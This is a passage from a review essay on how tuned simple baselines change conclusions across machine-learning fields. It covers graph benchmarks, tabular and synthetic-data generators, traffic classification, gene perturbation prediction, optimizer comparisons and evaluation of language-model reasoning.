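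A small trial on newer data supports the same conclusion as the controls. On pokec-regions, a social-network dataset from the GraphLand collection, GAT scored 46.2%, GCN 35.0% and the better of two FAF versions 31.2%. On hm-categories, another GraphLand dataset, GAT scored 68.0% and FAF 59.5%. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz had not fully searched FAF's settings, so they do not conclude that these datasets require learned aggregation. Still, the 15-point gap on pokec-regions is large, and GAT's lead over GCN suggests that learning how to weight neighbours helps on that dataset. If so, the ties on older datasets are more likely to reflect the data than a general inability of GNNs to learn.

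A decisive test would need either a better-trained network that breaks the ties or standard datasets in which researchers have planted useful distant information. GCN's history is a reason for caution. Before 2024, someone could have taken its 73.7% on Roman-Empire as the network's limit, but better tuning then added nearly 18 points.

The paper's advice to include a tuned FAF baseline in every study is sound whichever explanation is right, because readers need to know how much the learned aggregation adds to the score. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz also recommend retiring, where appropriate, datasets on which FAF reaches the state of the art, but this makes sense only if those datasets are too easy. If the networks are at fault, the same datasets could still be used to identify a future network that learns better. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz also ask for new benchmarks that need information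 from distant nodes.

### Separating features from structure

Other researchers have applied simple baselines to tasks that involve predicting one property of a whole graph, such as a molecule. Errica, Podda and colleagues had already shown in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2020) that GNNs could lose to baselines that ignore the edges. On PROTEINS, a dataset that researchers still use, their baseline scored 75.8% and the best of five GNNs scored 73.7%.

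*Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026) is a broader study that covers 26 datasets and separates the contribution of the features from that of the structure. A graph invariant is a number that depends only on how the nodes are connected, not on how they are labeled or ordered. One example is the Wiener index, the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. It is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 for the chain of four papers above, and 6 for four papers that all cite one another.

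Von Moos and colleagues gave different sets of inputs to XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. One set simply added up the features of all the nodes. Another added them up after summing over neighbours for several hops, much as FAF does with the sum reducer. A third contained only invariants, with no features. Higher scores are better on the first four rows below, and lower errors are better on the last:

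| Dataset | Summed features | Neighbourhood sums | Invariants only | Neighbourhood sums and invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (molecules) | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.836 | 0.824 |
| PROTEINS | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| COLLAB (research collaborations) | 0.587 | 0.747 | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Peptides-func | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.584 | 0.687 |
| ZINC (molecules, error) | 0.618 | 0.525 | 1.319 | 0.445 |

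Node features and graph structure both help on ZINC. COLLAB has no node features, so almost all of the performance comes from structure. On PROTEINS, adding structure to the summed features improves the score by less than one point, which helps explain why a baseline without edges did so well in 2020.

Von Moos and colleagues suggest that if adding invariants to the features doesn't improve scores, structure probably plays only a marginal role and the dataset may be unsuitable for testing graph methods. This rule has a problem on BACE, where adding invariants doesn't help, but invariants alone score just as well as the features. By the same reasoning, one could call the features marginal. More likely, the two kinds of input carry overlapping information, which one can notice only by looking at the scores for invariants alone.

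The comparison with published GNNs again depends on how well those networks were tuned. On Peptides-func, part of a collection meant to require information from distant nodes, GCN originally scored 0.593. Tönshoff and colleagues retuned it in 2024 and got 0.686. The combination of neighbourhood sums and invariants scored 0.687, more than nine points above the original GCN but essentially tied with the retuned one.

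Von Moos and colleagues also report that their baseline is not significantly worse than the best method on three established collections of datasets. This is weak evidence that the baseline matches the best method, because each comparison covers only two to four datasets. On the peptide collection, a method could rank an average of 15 places below the best of 20 methods and still not count as significantly worse. The baseline is clearly behind on some individual datasets, such as COLLAB, where it scores 79.7% and the best published network scores 85.5%.

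The baseline was much faster to tune. In the time XGBoost took to complete all 150 tuning trials, a standard GNN completed at most one. But computing the invariants can be slow. For COLLAB's dense graphs, it took about 35 seconds per graph on one processor core, or about two days for all 5,000 graphs. This work only has to be done once and is easy to divide among many cores.

Researchers often judge graph methods by expressivity, the ability to tell different graphs apart. On a standard test of 400 pairs of similar graphs, the study's full set of invariants distinguished 292, more than any GNN in the comparison, and a subset of four invariants distinguished the same 292. But the subset predicted labels less well than the full set on most datasets so, as with the lossless reducer, an input can identify a graph and still be hard to learn from.

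### Predicting which datasets will be easy

*Graph Label Alignment* (Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how easy a dataset is without training a GNN. The method summarises each graph twice, once with 48 numbers about its structure and once with the average of its node features. Two quick classifiers then predict the labels from each summary. Their average accuracy is the structural alignment score for the first summary and the feature alignment score for the second.

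Across 19 datasets, the mean of the two scores correlated at 0.94 with GCN's results and at 0.77 to 0.96 with those of three other networks. This suggests that GNNs do well mostly where simple summaries already do well.

The correlation weakens after accounting for the number of classes. Guessing gets about 50% on a balanced two-class dataset and 10% on a balanced ten-class one, so both the quick classifiers and the GNNs tend to score higher on datasets with fewer classes. Average alignment is above 61% on all 12 two-class datasets and below 47% on all seven with more classes. Among the two-class datasets alone, the correlation with GCN's scores drops to 0.76. It drops further, to 0.39, without AIDS, a collection of molecules on which nearly every method scores above 95%. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, correcting for chance would have made the scores easier to interpret.

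Low alignment also has several possible causes. The labels may be noisy, the quick classifiers may be too weak, or the label may depend on how features and structure fit together. On Letter-High, a dataset of drawn letters, average alignment is 31% and GCN scores only 41%, but GraphSAGE reaches 79%, so the data contains information about the labels that GCN did not capture.

To study the third cause, Akula and colleagues built artificial datasets called Twins. The two examples in each pair have the same edges and the same collection of node features, but the features are assigned to different nodes. In one version, positive examples have the features in order of PageRank, a measure of how central a node is, and negative examples have them in random order. A summary of the edges alone or the features alone can't separate the classes, but the edges and features together contain enough information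 to do so.

Akula and colleagues tested five networks, and all scored between 43% and 50% on the two-class versions, no better than guessing. They blame the final step, in which a network combines all its nodes into a single summary and may lose the information about which node had which feature. This is direct evidence that GNNs can miss information that is present, as Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz's second explanation requires. It does not settle whether that explanation is correct, because node classification has no such final step and nobody knows how often real datasets resemble Twins.

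### What newer benchmarks changed

In the 2025 position paper *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues argued that the field needed benchmarks grounded in real applications. Most of them then helped build a new collection, which *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents as a remedy for narrow tasks, inconsistent testing procedures and metrics that do not match what users need.

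GraphBench has 38 datasets from seven areas, including chip design, electronic circuits, weather forecasting and social networks, whereas many older datasets contain small molecules or citations. It supplies fixed training and test splits, metrics suited to each task and tuning scripts. Some of its test sets contain larger problems than the training data or come from a later period, so methods have to work on data that differs from what they were trained on.

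One group of tasks uses posts from the social network Bluesky. The goal is to predict the typical number of likes, replies and reposts that each user's future posts will get, given users' past posts and interactions. Stoll and colleagues included two baselines that ignore the edges. With edges that record who quoted whom, the better baseline had an average error of 0.784, compared with 0.768 for a plain GNN and 0.734 for the best GNN. They conclude from this comparison, which many older benchmark papers lacked, that information about relationships helps.

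A baseline without edges tests whether the graph helps, but not whether a network has to learn how to combine the neighbours. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz ran FAF on the same task with only the mean reducer and settings borrowed from another collection, and got an error of 0.661. With edges that record replies, FAF's error was 0.579 and the best GNN's was 0.669. These results are preliminary, but in both cases averaging the neighbours in advance did better than every network that Stoll and colleagues had reported.

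Von Moos and colleagues also improved on the best published results for three GraphBench tasks. The tasks are to predict the maximum flow through a network, such as the most water that a system of pipes can carry. With neighbourhood sums and invariants, their errors on the easy, medium and hard versions were 1.83, 5.30 and 5.26, compared with the best published errors of 3.44, 6.38 and 6.48. Neighbourhood sums alone reduced the errors slightly further, to 1.77, 5.16 and 5.20.

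Trained networks may still win on these five tasks. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz describe GraphBench's own baselines as untuned, and Luo and colleagues showed how much tuning can add. But GraphBench's large team set out to fix the field's benchmarks and included simple baselines, yet left out one that needs little compute and beat its best networks. This omission is a stronger argument for requiring tuned fixed-feature baselines than the ties on older datasets, because the missing baseline would have changed which method came first.

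## Re-tuned baselines in science, forecasting and tabular data

A well-tuned baseline can also shrink a paper's main result before publication. Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, tested one classification method on 95 datasets of seven kinds, including images, sound recordings, text, molecules and ordinary tables. In an early version of the benchmark, the method beat an untuned linear classifier by 41 points on three audio datasets. Lafrance then tuned XGBoost, the decision-tree program that von Moos and colleagues used on graphs, and found that it achieved most of that gain on the same inputs.

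### Keeping the inputs the same

Lafrance gave every method the same fixed features, such as the numbers a frozen pretrained network computes from a picture or recording, so any difference in score comes from the classifier. If a new system changed both the features and the classifier, readers couldn't tell which change helped.

Lafrance's classifier used TabICL, a pretrained model that labels a new row of numbers by comparing it with the training rows. Its settings were the same for every dataset. The baseline was the best of several methods that need little compute, including a tuned linear classifier and XGBoost with 50 tuning trials, so the comparison favoured it.

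On the 35 datasets that Lafrance used to compare kinds of data, the new method gained almost nothing on 30 and an average of 12.6 points on the other five. All five contain sounds, and they come from only three collections of recordings, because Lafrance counts the same recordings as two datasets if two programs computed their features.

The results also depended on how Lafrance picked among versions of the method. With the version that had the best test score on each dataset, the method won or tied (within one point) on 94.3% of the 35 datasets. With the version picked by validation score, as a real user would have to pick it, the method won or tied on 77.1%.

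A tie on the same features does not mean a dataset is easy, because the frozen network may have discarded information that a better classifier would need. Lafrance reports that specialised networks usually scored higher when fully retrained for one task, although this took 4 to 200 times as long.

### Recommenders and forecasters

Research on recommender systems went through a larger correction several years earlier. Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. A larger follow-up in 2021 found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

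*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that one-layer linear models outperformed the elaborate transformer networks of the time on nine datasets. PatchTST, a 2023 transformer that reads short stretches of a series instead of single time steps, generally did better than the linear models.

More recent doubts concern large pretrained forecasters, which researchers often reuse for classification, for example to tell from a phone's motion sensor whether its owner is walking or sitting. They use the forecaster's internal numbers as fixed features for a simple classifier. *Big Models, Small Gains* (Jain, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such forecasters, Reverso and Chronos-Bolt, on six datasets from MONSTER, a collection of large time-series datasets. It used 1%, 10% or 100% of the training labels, since pretraining should help most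 when labels are scarce.

The four baselines need no pretraining. Three pass random filters over the series and summarise the results, and the fourth records quantiles, such as the median, over fixed intervals. Jain and colleagues compared the best of six frozen versions with the best of the four baselines, which gave the forecasters more chances to get a lucky score. They also ran a copy of each forecaster with random weights. The difference in score between the original and its copy measures what pretraining contributed, separately from the network's design.

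| Dataset | Forecaster minus baseline, 1% of labels | 10% | 100% | Chronos-Bolt's gain from pretraining, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCIActivity (phone motion) | −16.9 | −5.1 | −1.9 | +22.9 |
| WISDM2 (phone motion) | −4.8 | −4.1 | −2.4 | +6.9 |
| CrowdSourced (brain signals) | +0.3 (tie) | −1.3 | −0.3 (tie) | +3.9 (tie) |
| InsectSound | −3.9 | −6.0 | −7.2 | +4.8 |
| FordChallenge (vehicle sensors) | −11.1 | −8.9 | not run | +3.1 |
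| LenDB (earthquake recordings) | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.1 | +16.9 |

The forecasters did reliably worse than the best baseline in 15 of 17 settings and tied with it in the other two. Pretraining clearly helped on five of the six datasets, but not enough to beat the best baseline. A paper that compared the forecasters only with their randomly initialized copies could truthfully have reported a gain of almost 23 points on UCIActivity, even though the best baseline was 17 points ahead of them.

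Part of the deficit arises because both forecasters rescale each series before processing it, which removes its original level and size. These can help to identify an activity, and adding a few summary statistics of the raw values recovered 6 to 9 points on UCIActivity. Training all of Reverso's weights on the task did not close the gap on the three datasets where Jain and colleagues tried it.

Baseline scores can be misleading too. On CrowdSourced with 1% of the labels, changing only the random seed of one baseline, MiniRocket, moved its accuracy from 59.1% to 65.5%. The study also covers only two forecasters, so others may do better.

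### Duplicates in network traffic

A traffic classifier uses the size, timing and direction of packets to predict which app or service produced an encrypted internet connection. *When Simple Model Just Works* (Jerabek, Luxemburk et al., 2025) tested a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the most similar connection in the training data and copies its label. Across 15 tasks from 12 datasets, the baseline scored on average only 2.9 points below the best published methods, and beat them on two.

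The main reason appears to be duplication. In more than half of the datasets, over 50% of the connections were redundant copies, because computers send the same requests repeatedly. A random split puts copies of the same connection in both the training and test sets, so the baseline only has to look them up. Baseline scores tended to be higher on datasets with more duplicates (rank correlation 0.74).

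Changing how the data is split gives more direct evidence. On a dataset of encrypted web-address lookups, the baseline scored 98.7% with a random split between training and test data, but 79.6% when Jerabek and colleagues used different network addresses for each.

Some duplicates also have conflicting labels, which lowers the highest possible score. If seven of ten identical connections have the label "Zoom" and three have "Teams", no classifier can get more than seven right. On three datasets for detecting attacks or suspicious traffic, the baseline scored within 0.15 points of this maximum.

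More complex methods did better against the baseline when the test data differed from the training data. In one dataset, scripts produced the training data and one test set, while people using Google services produced a second test set. The baseline trailed the best published method by 0.6 points on the scripted traffic and 9.4 points on the human traffic.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The human test set has only 83 connections, so the 9.4-point gap has a standard error of about 6.6 points, using the formula for two separate samples. Jerabek and colleagues also had no validation data for tuning the baseline on that dataset. On another dataset, tuning raised the baseline's accuracy from 55.2% to 72.6%.

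Two large datasets from a real network are more convincing. Each test used about a million connections recorded in the weeks after the training data, and the tuned baseline was 4.9 points behind on one dataset and 8.0 behind on the other. Methods can score higher on these datasets by using something that the lookup method lacks.

Comparing methods that use different inputs can hide or exaggerate such an advantage. On ISCXVPN2016, a widely used traffic dataset, the baseline lost to a method that also reads the contents of the packets, but it beat the best published method without access to the contents by 6 to 10 points.

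### Artificial patient records

Hospitals often cannot share patient records, so researchers have built programs that learn from a real table and generate artificial rows with similar patterns. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared three deep-learning generators with four simple ones. The two strongest simple generators were versions of SMOTE, a 2002 method that creates a new row by interpolating between similar real rows.

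Shrivastava cut eight public datasets to between 200 and 20,000 training rows and gave each tunable generator about 20 tuning trials. Shrivastava then trained standard classifiers on the generated rows, used them to make predictions for real people, and scored each generator by the average ROC-AUC of those predictions.

Shrivastava preregistered the experiment after a pilot but before the tuned runs, publishing the hypotheses, the analysis and the results that would count against them. The first prediction was that below 5,000 rows no deep generator would beat the best simple one. This held in 23 of 24 pairings of a dataset and a deep generator, where the deep generator never led by more than the variation between random seeds, even at the largest sizes. The exception was a single lead at 500 rows, which disappeared with more data.

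Shrivastava's second prediction, that the order of the three deep generators would change from one small sample size to the next, failed. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one reverses the other. With three generators, swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to one third. An average of 0.8 or more would refute the prediction, and the average was 0.806. Between 200 and 500 rows, the order changed on only one of the eight datasets.

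The margin was tiny, and without a published threshold Shrivastava could easily have called the rankings "fairly unstable". Contrary to another expectation, the simple methods' lead was clearest with more data. The best of them beat every deep generator on 62% of datasets at the three smallest sizes and on all datasets at 2,000 rows or more.

In 81% of comparisons, the gap between the top two methods was smaller than the variation between seeds, partly because the two versions of SMOTE repeatedly swapped ranks. Shrivastava therefore claims only that there is no measurable reason to prefer a deep generator for this purpose on small datasets. The deep models may also have been undertrained, since the search did not include training length.

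SMOTE's success comes with weaker privacy. An attacker who tries to tell whether a person's record was in the training data achieves a ROC-AUC of 0.740 against SMOTE, 0.567 against the deep generator TabDDPM and 0.530 against another, TVAE, where guessing gives 0.5. SMOTE's rows are useful because they stay close to real patients, but this also means they reveal more about those patients. A hospital that cares mainly about confidentiality could reasonably choose the method that came second on the main metric.

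### The dispute over gene perturbations

The most contested case comes from cell biology. In a perturbation experiment, researchers turn a gene up or down and measure how the activity, or expression, of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every gene and combination of genes would cost too much, so researchers have trained large neural networks to predict the outcomes. Several are foundation models, pretrained on data from millions of cells.

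Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep models with deliberately simple rules. For the first test they used the Norman dataset, in which experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline needs no training:

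predicted expression = expression after A + expression after B − expression in untreated cells

If a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbing A and 7 after perturbing B, the additive rule predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 after perturbing both. All seven deep models made larger errors than this rule.

The additive rule cannot predict interactions, where two perturbations together have an unexpected effect. Interactions are the main scientific reason to test pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No deep model identified them better than a rule that always predicts the expression of untreated cells.

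In the second test, the models predicted the effects of perturbing genes that were absent from the perturbation training data. One baseline was the average expression across all training perturbations. The other was a linear model:

*Y* ≈ *GWP*ᵀ + *b*

Here *Y* holds the expression of every gene under every perturbation, *G* describes each measured gene with ten numbers, *P* describes each perturbed gene with ten numbers, *W* is a small table of learned weights and *b* is the average. If all the weights are zero, the model predicts the average. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

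Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they used weak baselines. The linear model in the paper that introduced scGPT, one of the foundation models, seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation. Other comparisons used CPA, which was not designed for unseen perturbations.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, so some models may have been undertrained. They did ask the developers to check their code. The developers of CPA sent a correction, but it made the results worse. The tests covered four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

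### Are the metrics to blame?

A perturbation may noticeably affect only a few genes, and an error averaged over all of them can be lower for a useless prediction than for a useful one. Suppose an experiment measures 1,000 genes, each with typical noise of 0.2 units, and the perturbation changes 20 genes by 1 unit. A prediction of no change has an expected total squared error of 20 × 1² + 1,000 × 0.2² = 60. A model that predicts all 20 changes perfectly but is typically off by 0.2 units on the other 980 genes has a higher expected error of 980 × 0.2² + 1,000 × 0.2² = 79.2.

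*Diversity by Design* (2025) warned that metrics that reward averages could lead researchers to build uninformative models. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a reply from October 2025, checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets with positive and negative controls. A well-calibrated metric should give a clearly better score to a prediction known to be good than to an uninformative one. Mean squared error often failed this test, as did a common measure of correlation with the changes from untreated cells. Metrics that gave more weight to the affected genes, or that ranked predictions, did better. On those metrics, deep models beat the average, the no-change rule and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive rule.

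This was a fair way to choose metrics, because the controls do not depend on how well the deep models perform. But two of the four baselines, the average and the no-change rule, are trivial predictors, so beating them shows only that a model has learned something. The additive rule is the stronger baseline for pairs of genes, and the deep models beat it only in some cases.

Changing the metric can also create new problems, such as missing false predictions in genes it leaves out. In the example above, measuring error on only the 20 affected genes gives 20.8 for the no-change rule and 0.8 for the model, which seems right, but a model that also predicted huge false changes in the other 980 genes would get the same 0.8. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) raise this objection in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a set of slides that lists advantages and drawbacks of every proposed metric.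 In the original study, they had also tried several metrics and sets of genes, including the most affected genes, and the deep models still lost.

Another problem is that all perturbed cells may differ from untreated cells in similar ways, for example because they are stressed. The average of the training perturbations captures this shared shift and can score well without predicting the effects specific to each perturbation. *Systema*, a 2025 framework that tries to measure what remains after removing the shift, found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

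### What the 2026 studies add

Pretrained models have shown clearer advantages on larger datasets. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 600 models. On the Norman data, it too found little advantage over simple baselines. On a collection with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some pretrained features clearly helped. In one cell line, the best features closed 77% of the gap between the training average and the estimated experimental error. This percentage comes from the skill formula in the Finley case, with the training average as the reference and experimental error as the perfect score. A combination of many feature sources closed the whole gap in two of the four cell lines.

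Cole and colleagues used an error measure close to the one that critics distrust, so poor metrics cannot be the only reason for the earlier failures. The type of information mattered more. The best features came from gene functions, written descriptions of genes and known protein interactions, while features from cell-expression models such as scGPT were less useful.

The program that turned these features into predictions was also very simple, averaging the outcomes for the most similar genes in the training data. Three methods that were more elaborate used the same features, and some took about 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but none did better. The study therefore supports pretraining much more than it supports complicated predictors. Cole and colleagues work mainly at GenBio AI, which makes some of the tested models, though not the ones that performed best.

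Their results do not directly contradict the 2025 benchmark, because the two studies used different baselines. One of Cole and colleagues' main baselines draws its gene features only from untreated cells. The linear model in the 2025 benchmark learned its features from the training perturbations, and features from scGPT did not consistently outperform them. The strongest method in that benchmark was a linear model whose perturbation features came from experiments on another cell line, which is also a form of pretraining.

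Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, compared 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 metrics, and found that the best method depended on the task. Additive and linear baselines often beat deep models at predicting the effect of perturbing two genes together if the training data included one or both of the single perturbations. PerturbNet, a deep model, was clearly the best at identifying which genes change, with an average overlap of 0.56 between predicted and observed genes in the test on unseen single-gene perturbations. It generates a varied population of cells instead of one average cell, and the statistical tests used to decide whether a gene has changed depend on that variation.

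These tests can also mislead because many methods predict only one average profile, and evaluation software often copies it once for every real cell. The test then treats the copies as independent measurements that agree perfectly. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, calculate that comparing 100 copies with 100 untreated cells inflates the test statistic about 7.6 times, although the prediction has not changed. Very weak predicted effects can therefore count as discoveries. When the researchers raised the number of genes from 50 to as many as 4,000, the top method on one affected metric changed in 86.7% of evaluations.

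When Panagopoulos and colleagues limited this effect, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) did best overall with features from a database of gene functions and second best with features from a foundation model. Both versions beat a simple linear model and a graph neural network, but they didn't tune any of the methods, so the ranking could change with tuning.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests why deep models and simple baselines keep tying on overall averages. It measures how much of the achievable improvement a simple baseline already captures for each perturbation. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of cases and did poorly on about 30%. Deep models beat the baselines on that 30%, where they were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly.

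The selection of cases may exaggerate this advantage. Two equally good methods that make unrelated mistakes would each seem better on the cases where the other did worst. A fairer test would use separate data, such as a repeat of the experiment, to pick the hard cases. However, the hard cases are also those whose effects differ most from the dataset's average, so an average predicts them poorly.

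Some failures seem to come from the models themselves. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) traced the problem in one family of models to an early layer that squeezes every perturbation into a small space estimated from the training examples. Predictions were reliable only when the true response resembled one from training. These models could still beat baselines on unusual perturbations, since a model can be better than an average and still be unreliable.

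Dataset curation also affects how well simple methods perform. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, found that always predicting the most common answer for each gene was 62% to 80% accurate on curated benchmarks but far less accurate on the full, unfiltered data.

A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models help. The evidence rules out the strongest claims on both sides. Pretrained information can improve predictions by a wide margin, but elaborate networks often add little to it, and the additive rule is still hard to beat for pairs of genes. Researchers would have learned this sooner if the first papers had included the additive rule and a working linear model.

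### Newer tabular models and boosted trees

One objection to requiring strong baselines is that reviewers might reject new methods before anyone can improve them, since a new method has had little tuning and often loses to an old one at first. Tabular data is a good test of this objection because the existing methods there were unusually hard for deep learning to beat. *Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly, 2026) cites work by Grinsztajn and colleagues in which tree-based methods beat deep networks on tabular data. Boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, became the standard baseline.

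New models still appeared, including TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables. Its first version came out in 2022 and handled only about 1,000 training rows. Its developers claimed an advantage on small datasets, so they did not need to beat trees everywhere. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) then reported that a new version outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The new version took 2.8 seconds, while the earlier methods were tuned for four hours. Results were more mixed on TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark that Erickson and colleagues introduced in 2025, where pretrained models did especially well on smaller datasets but boosted trees remained strong contenders.

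Lafrance's 2026 study included 59 usable datasets from TabArena. Without per-dataset tuning, TabICL beat or tied the best low-compute baseline on 91.5% of them. Most of these results were ties, and only four datasets showed meaningful gains. The scoring may explain part of the contrast with the results for TabPFN. Lafrance counts any difference of up to one point as a tie, so a model with many small leads would look much less impressive than in a table of average ranks.

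Newer tabular models have caught up with tuned trees and overtaken them on some small datasets. They also save users the work of tuning, a benefit that final scores don't measure. Comparison with a strong baseline made these wins more believable and did not stop progress. In forecasting, transformers likewise improved soon after losing to linear models.

Two successful recoveries cannot show that strong baselines never do harm. Researchers seldom publish the methods they abandon after a tuned baseline beats them, so nobody knows how many would have improved with more work.

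## Re-tuned baselines in language-model research

Tuning a baseline takes far more compute when every trial requires training a language model, so researchers often reuse someone else's settings. This habit has inflated claims about optimizers in particular.

### Faster training

AdamW has long been the usual optimizer for language models. Papers on newer optimizers often claim to train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but several of them ran AdamW with settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only that recipe's learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the model, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that only matched well-tuned AdamW would have looked up to twice as fast in such a comparison.

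Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. Each search began with settings similar to those in the optimizer's original paper. They tried a list of values for one setting while holding the rest fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text) by more than 0.003. They repeated this across the settings until no single change helped. For one small AdamW model, a longer warm-up and smaller batches of text lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. A full search needed too much computing for most of the largest models, so they estimated the best settings from the pattern in smaller models.

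To turn losses into speeds, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results:

loss = *αD*^(−*B*) + *β*

Here *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted for each model size. The speed-up is the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a rival optimizer's loss, divided by the amount the rival used. If the rival used 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

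| Parameters in the model | Speed-up of the best rivals over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |

Even the 1.1-fold speedup made no visible difference to the largest models' test results. Across ten language tests, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%, and the one trained with Muon, among the strongest of the new optimizers, averaged 66.98%. The fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But that prediction is extrapolated from models at most about a sixth of that size, and the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a version of Muon.

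Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and ranked two other optimizers, Mars and AdEMAMix, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each correction. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier corrections, which favours optimizers designed to average out noise, so each ranking may be right for its own hardware.

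Two of the original papers show the value and the limits of a tuning requirement. The Soap paper tuned AdamW separately and claimed a speed-up of 1.4, closer than any other paper's claim to what Wen and colleagues measured. The Sophia paper also met the requirement by tuning AdamW's learning rate, but its baseline was still too weak. Its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

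### Gains in reasoning

When researchers train an existing language model further, the natural baseline is the original model, but they can underrate it by measuring it badly. This has happened repeatedly in work on mathematical reasoning, where models attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcement learning makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how stable reasoning scores are. A popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers, and scores varied by 5 to 15 points on the smallest tests. This is unsurprising, since the standard error for a model that scores 30% on 30 questions is 8.4 points. Changing the temperature, which controls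 how randomly the model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. Yet some papers had based their scores on one attempt per question, while others had averaged 64 attempts.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested several models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The improvements on AIME'24 all fell within the range of scores that the starting model produced under different random seeds. A real gain could still fall within that range, because an average over many runs varies much less than a single run, but they also found few statistically significant improvements. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, although this cannot remove the luck in which 30 questions the contest included.

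Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from Qwen2.5-Math, a base model without the earlier reasoning training, but the resulting models often still scored lower than the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. Many models trained with reinforcement learning also did much worse on the following year's AIME, while the scores of models trained to imitate worked solutions dropped less. The experiments with seeds covered only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies.

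Unequal numbers of attempts can also make a starting model look weak. Many papers report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), researchers often give the trained model a large *k* and the starting model a much smaller one. A model that solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of solving it at least once in eight. A trained model given eight attempts could therefore appear to triple the score of a starting model given one, even if it had learned nothing. Several prominent gains shrank or disappeared once the conditions matched.

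Some studies found that rewarding a model at random, or even for wrong answers, raised its mathematics scores. A random reward is a useful baseline because it carries no information about which attempts succeeded. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that these gains appeared mostly in the Qwen2.5 models and seldom in others such as Llama, and attributes them to contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond the starting model's abilities. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model something, but that higher scores on the older tests are poor evidence that it has.

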